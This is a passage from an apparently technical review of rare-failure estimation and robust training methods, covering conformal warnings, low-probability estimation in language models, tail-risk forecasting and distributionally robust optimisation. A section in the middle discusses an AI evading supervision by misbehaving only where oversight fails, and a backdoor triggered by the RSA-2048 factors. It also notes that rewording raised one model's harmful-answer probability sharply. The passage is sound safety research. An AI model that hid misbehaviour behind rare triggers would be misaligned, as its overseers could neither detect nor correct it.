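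The proof requires only that the new situation and the examples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even with a poor simulator, but the warnings are then useless. In a second application, the system had to predict when a robot would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms in 11% of the successful attempts. When Luo and colleagues replaced the predicted score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%. On driving data from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the false alarm rate stayed well below 1%.

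The 5% is an average over both the choice of the 30 examples and new situations, so an unlucky set of examples can produce a system that misses more. If the threshold is the highest of 30 scores, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Reducing this probability to 5% takes 59 examples, the same number as for a fixed system. The saving in data therefore comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. Luo and colleagues describe a larger saving because they compare their method with Hoeffding's bound, which would require about 600 examples.

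Misses may also happen in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. A snowstorm could cause the system to fail in many cars on the same evening without violating the guarantee.

The method also cannot reach very low miss rates with so few examples unless it gives many false alarms. Luo and colleagues proved that any warning system that relies only on the ranking of T dangerous examples, and guarantees a miss rate of ε, must give false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations. With 30 examples and a miss rate of one in a thousand, it must give false alarms in at least about 97% of safe situations.

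### Rare human behaviour on the highway

Whether a self-driving car crashes depends partly on what other drivers do. Many planning methods therefore learn a distribution of human behaviour from data and keep the car clear of every path whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold. The safety guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates.

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick examined those probabilities using recordings of cars on German highways. The methods they surveyed guaranteed safety with a failure probability of 0.001 at best. If that applies to each ten seconds of driving, the car could violate the guarantee about every three hours. They argue for a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving.

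For each recorded trajectory in their test data, they collected training trajectories that began almost identically in similar traffic. They fitted a model to these and computed a tube that a car should leave with probability δ. Then they counted how many cars left it. They made the task easier by telling the models which lane each driver was heading for and by testing only on situations that also occurred in the training data.

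Gaussian models, in which deviations follow a bell curve, were reasonably accurate down to a δ of about 0.01. Below that, their estimates of the probability of rare events were often off by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four bell curves did no better. More data cannot fix this, because the bell curve has the wrong shape for rare behaviour. In a test on artificial data, Cheng and colleagues saw no improvement from using more than 10,000 training points.

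They also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape and looks for the smallest tube containing a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories. More data did help here, but slowly, as the smallest δ at which the method was accurate fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data. If this trend continued, reaching a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

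The projection extends far beyond the recorded data, so the figure is rough, but the inverse proportion agrees with the 3/n rule. Cheng and colleagues also argue that no other method can need less data. However, the theorem they cite is about the hardest distributions, and knowledge of how people drive could make the problem easier. They suggest using rules that drivers follow, such as that a driver who slows down to let a car merge will not then speed up and hit it. A guarantee built on such rules would fail whenever a driver broke one.

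### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ are indistinguishable in 10,000 tests, since both almost always give zero failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate such small probabilities, a task they call low probability estimation. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this task as an open problem for alignment, because an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail.

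Wu and Hilton studied small language models of one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight simple distributions, such as random English words, choosing each token (a word or word fragment) independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs of the model. If the event never occurred in that many random samples, the test could certify only that its probability was below 4.6 in 100,000.

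Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. Importance sampling draws prompts from another distribution Q, under which the event is common, and weights each prompt that triggers the event by P(x)/Q(x) to correct for the change. Suppose a single prompt with probability 10⁻⁸ under P causes every failure. If Q produces that prompt a tenth of the time, each failure counts as 10⁻⁷ and the average over all draws is about 10⁻⁸. A few hundred draws are enough for a good estimate.

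Importance sampling works only if the search finds failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled 256-bit code using a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but we can easily estimate that code's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

They therefore also tried a method that needs no examples of failure. It records the model's internal activations on n samples, splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated components, and pairs every first component with every second to make n² synthetic samples. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but the method treats the two components as independent, which they may not be. It performed better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

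*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to give probabilities that were too high. The paper also introduced a third method, which splits a rare event into stages. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to failure and generates new ones near them. If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, eight stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁸.

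This method was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may well prefer an estimate that errs on the high side. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and they tested only the same small models.

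The most detailed criticism is *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work. It argues that the probability of failure often depends on facts about the world that the model does not contain. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If no sampled prompt had all three, the 3/n rule excludes only probabilities above 3 in 10,000, so the true value could be tens of millions of times the estimate that assumes independence.

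A deliberately chosen trigger is even harder to detect with random tests. The essay describes an AI system that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has yet factored. Any test distribution that people can write today gives the correct factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be close to zero.

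The Center usually replies that an estimate need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about the probability. The critic, who worked there for a year, could not explain what that means, but is more hopeful about using the estimates as a training signal to minimise, since this does not require them to be accurate probabilities in deployment. This distinction seems fair, because the correlation objection undermines claims about failure rates in deployment, but an estimate can be wrong about those rates and still guide training towards a safer model.

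### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A developer can measure how risk grows across a small test and extend the trend, instead of estimating a rare probability directly. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even a request it nearly always refuses has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the request's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of requests.

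For a request with elicitation probability q, they compute a score ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The natural logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is approximated by the line aψ + b, where a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the highest score should lie near the point where this share equals 1/n, so the forecast is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

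Experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

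A developer could use such forecasts to spot a problem before release, but the forecasts depend on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a widely used model may receive billions of requests a day. They also assumed that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

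Most of their experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. This let them estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

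They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer.

Rewording a request also changed the estimate. For one request to the same model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 when another AI model rephrased it without trying to defeat the safeguards. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. The smallest estimates are also hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary samples without a harmful answer rule out only probabilities above 3 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell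 and colleagues relied on other language models to judge which answers were harmful.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often rare behaviours occur without access to model weights, including in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long answers, which waste computing power, and in open-weight models also for endless repetition. Like Parulekar and Liu, they split the rare event into stages. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, while plain sampling with that many could at best certify a rate below 1.5%.

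Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by using a separate language model to convert random numbers into tokens. The probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model for this step. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same artificial distribution, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

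## Giving more weight to the worst training points

Tests can measure how often a model fails, but lowering the failure rate requires changing how the model is trained. The easiest change is to reweight the existing training points, because this needs no new data. Without new inputs, however, reweighting would miss the spike in the one-load example.

### The common form

Let ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_N(θ) be the losses of a model with parameters θ on the N training points. Ordinary training minimises their mean, which gives each point a weight of 1/N. Reweighting methods instead solve

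min over θ of [ max over q in Q of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) ],

where the weights q₁, …, q_N are non-negative and sum to one, and Q is the set of weightings that the developer allows. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the choice of Q subjective, because nobody knows which distribution the model will meet in use. Since such weights form a probability distribution over the training points, this approach is a kind of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means training against the worst distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution.

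Training alternates between finding the weights in Q that maximise the weighted loss and adjusting θ to reduce the loss under those weights. The losses can be the usual measure of inaccuracy or the violation function.

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 on four training points, with a mean of 0.6. One change to its parameters would cut the worst loss from 2.0 to 1.5 but add 0.2 to each of the others. The mean would rise to 0.625, so ordinary training would avoid this change. The average of the two largest losses would fall from 1.1 to 0.95, so a method that trains on the worst half would make the change.

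In a large dataset, a rare failure has far less than a quarter of the total influence. The single 100 MW error in the earlier grid example adds only 0.125 to the mean squared error over 80,000 training points. If the average covers only the worst 0.1% of points (80 points), the same error adds 125. Its contribution to the gradient, which determines how strongly it affects the parameter updates, grows by the same factor of 1,000.

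### All the weight on the worst point

If Q contains every possible weighting, the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the point with the largest loss. The weighted loss in the example is then 2.0, and training minimises the worst-case risk over the training set.

Putting all the weight on the worst point is the most direct choice, but it is awkward to use. The algorithm has to evaluate every training point to find the worst one, then learns from that point alone. Once that point's loss falls below another's, all the weight moves to the other point. A single wrongly labelled point can also dominate training (see the next section).

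### The worst fraction of points

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) spreads the weight over more points by capping each point's weight at 1/(αN), where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and four points, the cap is 1/2, so the weighted loss is highest when the two largest losses each get half the weight, which gives 1.1. With α = 0.25, the cap is 1, so all the weight can go to the largest loss, which gives 2.0.

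CVaR can also be calculated without sorting the losses. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, give the standard threshold form:

CVaR = min over t of [ t + (1/(αN)) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − t) ].

In the example with α = 0.5, a threshold of t = 0.2 gives 0.2 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.1. Thresholds of 0 and 1 give higher values, 1.2 and 1.5. An algorithm can adjust t and the model's parameters together, and points with losses below t have no effect on the parameters.

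CVaR is also the largest average loss under any distribution that makes no training point more than 1/α times as likely as before. It therefore bounds the average loss under the kind of distribution shift described in the previous section, with c = 1/α. For example, if the CVaR for the worst half is 1.1, the average loss stays at or below 1.1 as long as no point becomes more than twice as common. This bound holds only for shifts among the training points.

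A simple approximation is to sort the examples in each batch (the small random subset of data used for one training step) by loss and train only on the top share. Hard example mining, which engineers used to train object detectors, for example, similarly updates the model mainly on the examples with the highest losses. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an earlier method of this type, which uses only the k largest losses in each batch, is essentially the batch version of CVaR.

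### Exponential weights

Instead of capping each weight, a developer can limit how far the weights as a whole move away from equality. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

KL(q) = Σ qᵢ ln(N qᵢ).

It is zero for equal weights and reaches ln N when one point has all the weight. A KL ball of radius ρ contains every weighting with KL(q) ≤ ρ. To find the worst weighting in the ball, we subtract λ · KL(q) from the weighted loss, where λ is a positive number that depends on ρ, and maximise the result. Because the weights must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ must equal the same constant:

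ℓᵢ − λ(ln(N qᵢ) + 1) = constant, and therefore qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

A point whose loss is higher by λ gets about 2.7 times as much weight. In the example, the worst point's weight is 0.29 for λ = 10, 0.68 for λ = 1 and 0.93 for λ = 0.5. The middle value corresponds to a ball of radius 0.41. Developers often choose λ directly and minimise

λ ln( (1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ),

a soft maximum that moves from the mean towards the largest loss as λ shrinks. For the same three values of λ, it is 0.63, 1.00 and 1.34. Unlike CVaR, this method gives every point some weight.

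Boosting, a technique from the 1990s, also relies on growing weights. It trains a series of simple classifiers, raising the weight of the points that the latest one got wrong, and combines the classifiers into one. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) applied a related procedure to neural networks that read handwritten digits under several kinds of image corruption, in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*. In each round, they trained a network with more weight on the corruptions that had caused the most loss so far. The weights were proportional to exp(η × accumulated loss), where η sets how quickly they change, and the final classifier averaged all the networks.

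Chen and colleagues proved that, for losses between 0 and 1, if each round finds the best network for its weights, then after T rounds the worst average loss over m corruptions is within √(2 ln m / T) of the best possible. With four corruptions, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes 278 networks, one per round. They also showed that finding a single best solution is computationally intractable in general, even when minimising any fixed weighted average is easy. Practical methods therefore adjust the weights while training one network, which loses the guarantee.

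### Weights on groups

Sometimes developers know in advance which kinds of input are likely to cause trouble. Group DRO divides the training set into groups and minimises the largest group average:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (mean loss in group g) ].

Suppose one group contains the points with losses 0.1 and 2.0, and the other contains those with 0.1 and 0.2. The group averages are 1.05 and 0.15, so training concentrates on the first group. Averaging within groups makes the method less sensitive to one bad label, but it can also hide a high loss on a dangerous input.

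*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most widely used algorithm, which keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws a training example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. If both groups in the example above start at 0.5 and η = 1, updating each group's weight once with its average loss raises the first group's weight to 0.71. Five such updates with unchanged losses raise it to 0.99. Tracking the weights adds less than 5% to training time.

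A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by drawing equally often from every group. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, the robust solution is always one of the minimisers of some fixed weighted loss. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The researchers also give a non-convex example with two data points, where the best possible worst-case loss is 0.6 but minimising any fixed weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

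### A limit on every point

Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, look for any model whose loss satisfies ℓᵢ(θ) ≤ ε at every training point, instead of minimising the average loss. The developer chooses the limit ε. If the loss is the violation function and ε is zero, this is exactly the training-point requirement.

Each point has a multiplier μᵢ, which starts at zero and serves as its weight. At every step the algorithm sets

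μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + s(ℓᵢ − ε)),

where s is a step size, and then adjusts θ to reduce Σ μᵢ ℓᵢ(θ). In the example with ε = 0.5 and s = 1, the worst point's multiplier rises to 1.5 while the others stay at zero. If its loss then falls to 1.2, the multiplier still grows, to 2.2, because the limit is still broken. If the loss next falls to 0.3, the multiplier drops to 2.0. Another point gains a multiplier only if its own loss rises above 0.5.

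The new method puts no pressure on a loss that is already below the limit, whereas minimising the largest loss pushes that loss as low as possible. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the extra pressure can cause overfitting. The new method needs about the same resources as ordinary training, since it stores only one extra number per point.

Some limits are impossible to meet, for instance when two copies of a photograph have different labels. The multipliers then keep growing and destabilise training. To prevent this, Ramirez and colleagues let the model exceed each limit by a slack uᵢ, with a penalty proportional to uᵢ². The best multiplier is then proportional to max(0, ℓᵢ − ε), so it stays finite. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) caps the multipliers instead. In a curve-fitting example, a cap of 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the points and produced a smoother curve that generalised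 better. A follow-up, *Learning Samples Importance* (2026), computes the multipliers with a learned function.

### The cost in gradient noise

Concentrating the weights qᵢ makes each training step noisier, because the step depends on fewer points. If all points are equally variable, the weighted average is as noisy as an unweighted average of 1/Σqᵢ² points. This number is called the effective number of points.

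| Rule | Weights for losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 | Weighted loss | Effective number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.29 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.68 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.93 | 1.87 | 1.1 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
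| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

Gradient noise is a serious problem for CVaR with a small α. Curi and colleagues point out that only about a fraction α of the points in a random batch affect the parameters, and the formula multiplies their gradients by 1/α. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 128, about six points count, each with 20 times its usual gradient. Larger batches help, but *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) says that the required sample size grows faster during training when the method focuses on a smaller part of the tail.

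Levy and colleagues proved that for convex losses, the number of gradient calculations needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α. They also proved that no algorithm that learns from random samples can do much better in the worst case. Training on the worst 5% can therefore take about 20 times as many calculations as training on the mean.

Batches also tend to underestimate CVaR, since a small batch may miss the worst points. If a batch consists of two independent draws from the four example points, its worst half is the draw with the larger loss. That loss averages 0.96 over all possible batches, while the true CVaR is 1.1. But in experiments with linear classifiers, Levy and colleagues found that this bias became negligible with batches of only ten. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient calculations than methods that process the whole dataset at every step.

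One remedy for the noise is to draw difficult points more often instead of multiplying their gradients. Curi and colleagues start with uniform sampling and gradually raise the probability of drawing points with high losses, so that most of each batch is useful. Wang and colleagues instead never train on less than the worst half of a batch, because a much smaller share leads to large, unstable updates, especially early in training.

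Good performance on the tail of the training set also carries over less reliably to new data. Curi and colleagues bound the gap between CVaR on N training points and its true value by a term proportional to 1/(α√N). For the worst 5% (α = 0.05), keeping this bound as tight as the one for the mean takes 400 times as much data.

### Group DRO on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The task in CelebA was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The task in MultiNLI was to decide whether one sentence follows from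 another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in this dataset, so the rarest group contained sentences that include such words but do follow from the other sentence.

Ordinary training gave high average test accuracy (97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%), but accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

Group DRO with standard settings did little to change this. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and reached just 66.4% on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so all the group losses were close to zero and reweighting them had hardly any effect.

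The researchers therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. On the two image datasets, they increased the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000. With this stronger penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. A network that cannot fit everything has to make some errors, and ordinary training left most of them in the rare groups, even on the training data. Stopping training early had a similar effect and also worked on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%.

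The regularised group DRO network still generalised worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, its accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

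They then compared group DRO with ordinary training and with training that samples every group equally often. They tuned all three methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal draws | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: equal draws | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
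| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On the two image datasets, sampling equally from each group provided more than 85% of the improvement in the worst group, so knowing the groups mattered more than adapting their weights. On MultiNLI, all of the improvement came from adapting the weights. MultiNLI's groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling seems to have overemphasized the rarest one.

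Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains when they repeated the Waterbirds comparison in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They used one fixed training recipe for every method and ran each three times. Ordinary training reached 76.6% accuracy in the worst group. Equal group weights gave 80.6%, the best run of the 2019 algorithm gave 81.4%, and a softer exponential weighting of the groups gave 82.4%. The differences between the last three are within the variation between runs. These accuracies are lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how well developers tune both group DRO and its competitors.

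In the repeat, about a fifth of the batches of 128 contained no examples of a rare group, waterbirds on land. When that happens, a method that calculates its weights from each batch alone concentrates on the worst group present. The 2019 algorithm avoids this because its weights carry over from one step to the next. It did about two percentage points better than group DRO with weights recalculated for each batch.

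### Weights on single points

The evidence for reweighting is weaker without groups. Hanselle and colleagues also tested exponential weights on individual points, giving each robust method the same tuning budget. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. When they chose settings using clean validation images, the error rate was 25.1% with ordinary training and 26.0% with exponential weights. Training on images altered to raise the loss reduced the error rate to 19.5%. This method is a form of DRO that moves points, and a later section covers it.

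In a second test, they trained a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on comparisons of helpfulness and tested it on comparisons of harmlessness. The error rate was 49.0% with ordinary training and 49.2% with exponential weights, both about as bad as guessing. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced it to 38.8%. These results are expected when the test inputs differ in kind from the training data, since reweighting can't, for example, make blurred photographs more common in a training set that has none.

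Exponential weights were more useful when combined with training on altered images. In a separate comparison, adding them to this training reduced the error from 20.8% to 17.3%.

Ramirez and colleagues tested training with a limit on each example's loss in three tasks. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they required the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on every training image. Test accuracy was 92%, compared with 93% for ordinary training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On validation data, the limits produced fewer very high losses than ordinary training, but also fewer very low ones. CVaR, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst examples, was lower with the limits for every fraction they examined.

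The third task, estimating people's ages from photographs, shows that limiting the error on training points may do little to limit it on other inputs. With ages scaled to a standard deviation of one, the largest squared error under ordinary training was 0.37 on the training set and 11.11 on the test set. The best version with slack reduced the training maximum to 0.30, but its test maximum was 11.42. Across all the versions, the test maximum stayed between 10.78 and 12.39. Average test error did fall in some versions, from 0.42 to as low as 0.37.

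The strict version, which required zero error everywhere, did worse than ordinary training even on the training set, with a maximum error of 0.87. The dataset contains duplicate photographs labelled with different ages, so zero error was impossible.

### Reweighting for reasoning models

In January 2026, researchers at Tencent applied group DRO to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, started from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. For each problem the model writes four solutions, and a program checks whether each answer is correct. Each solution receives the score

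A = (reward − mean reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four,

and training makes solutions with positive scores more likely.

Ordinary training treats all problems alike, so many updates go to problems that the model can already solve. Panaganti and colleagues sorted problems into ten groups by how often recent sets of eight attempts had contained a correct solution. The groups therefore change as the model improves, and no one has to label them in advance. They tested two methods separately:

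- Reweighting problems: the algorithm keeps a running average of each group's loss and multiplies the scores of its solutions by a weight that grows exponentially with that average.
- Reallocating attempts: the algorithm gives some groups more attempts per problem and others fewer, while keeping the overall average at four.

The researchers trained three sizes of the openly available Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

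| Model size (parameters) | Standard training | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Average performance improved by between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points, though these gains are probably somewhat overstated because the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, reweighting raised accuracy in the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%, while a simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7%.

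In this setting, reweighting has no effect on a problem when all four solutions are wrong. Each reward then equals the mean, so every score is zero whatever the weight, and the hardest problems contribute no more than before. Extra attempts can help because one of them may succeed. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is 19% with four attempts and 46% with twelve.

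Panaganti and colleagues derived a rule for dividing the attempts, based on how much the update from a single attempt varies within each group. Noise is lowest when the number of attempts in each group is proportional to the square root of that variance, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many. They estimate that the actual allocation made the training signal 23% to 37% less noisy than equal allocation with the same number of attempts.

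The researchers describe the reweighting as a curriculum that stays just ahead of the model's ability. Early in training, the weights did favour easier groups more than the data did. But equal weights on all ten groups would produce the same pattern when most problems are in the hardest group, so the pattern is weak evidence that the method finds the most useful problems. Both methods also slow down the score computation in each training step. For the middle-sized model, it takes 0.36 seconds with reweighting and 0.45 seconds with reallocation, up from 0.04 seconds.

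## When reweighting fails because of the data or the model

Reweighting helped with rare groups of birds and faces, but it could not prepare a classifier for blurred photographs when the training set had none, because no choice of weights can make up for missing inputs. It can also fail because labels are wrong, because a network fits all its training data, or because the groups or the loss do not match the danger. Some of these failures can be partly repaired.

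### Inputs with zero weight

Every reweighting method minimises a weighted sum Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) over the training points, so an input outside the training set has weight zero. If two models θ and θ′ have the same loss at every training point, then

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) = Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ′) for every weighting q,

and the maximum over any set Q of weightings is also the same for both. Reweighting therefore cannot favour the one-load grid network without a spike at 80.5 MW over the same network with the spike. Hanselle and colleagues point out that a finite training set gives no probability to regions where it has no examples, and this is one reason to add altered or synthetic inputs.

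A guarantee for new inputs needs an assumption about what happens between the training points. Loukas and colleagues assume that the loss and the classifier's output change at a limited rate, and they choose weights that make the training data resemble a uniform sample of the domain. Their bound on the average loss over the domain is the weighted training loss plus several error terms. One of these depends on how well the sample represents its source, and in high dimensions it shrinks about as slowly as the covering radius. Another is

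2β √(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where β is the largest weight allowed, n is the number of training points and 1 − δ is the confidence. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 10,000 points and 95% confidence, this term is 0.05 if β is 1 and 0.49 if β is 10. Large weights correct an uneven dataset but weaken the guarantee, which in any case covers only an average.

### Wrong labels and outliers

A wrong label usually produces a high loss, so methods that look for high losses give it extra weight. Suppose a generator should produce 42 MW at a certain demand, and the training set has 100 solved examples at that demand. In one of them, a typing error has turned 42 into 24. If a model has to learn a single output from these examples and the loss is the squared error, the result depends on the training rule:

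| What training minimises | Learned output |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 41.8 MW |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 38.4 MW |
| Largest loss | 33.0 MW |

If one label contains a typing error, minimising the largest loss puts the output halfway between the right answer and the mistyped one, even with a million correct examples.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and a related DRO method were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were accurate and stable.

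That test alone does not prove that wrong labels caused the problem, since removing a fifth of the data also removes correct but hard examples. More convincingly, when the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

Their remedy, also called DORO, sorts the examples in each batch by loss, drops the share ε with the highest loss, and applies DRO to the rest. With CVaR, this means minimising the average loss over the worst fraction α of the remaining examples. In the generator example, setting ε to 1% removes the typing error, and the model learns 42 MW.

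The next table gives worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, the CelebA faces and CivilComments, a set of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO did best on all three, although its lead over CVaR on CivilComments is within the uncertainty of the runs.

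Loss alone cannot distinguish a rare danger from a wrong label, which is a problem for safety. In one CelebA test, Zhai and colleagues dropped 1% of the examples in each batch. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so the dropped share was larger than the whole group. Worst-group accuracy rose as the dropped share, ε, increased to 0.5%, then fell. The researchers could tune ε only because they had a validation set with group labels.

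### Noise-tolerant methods since 2025

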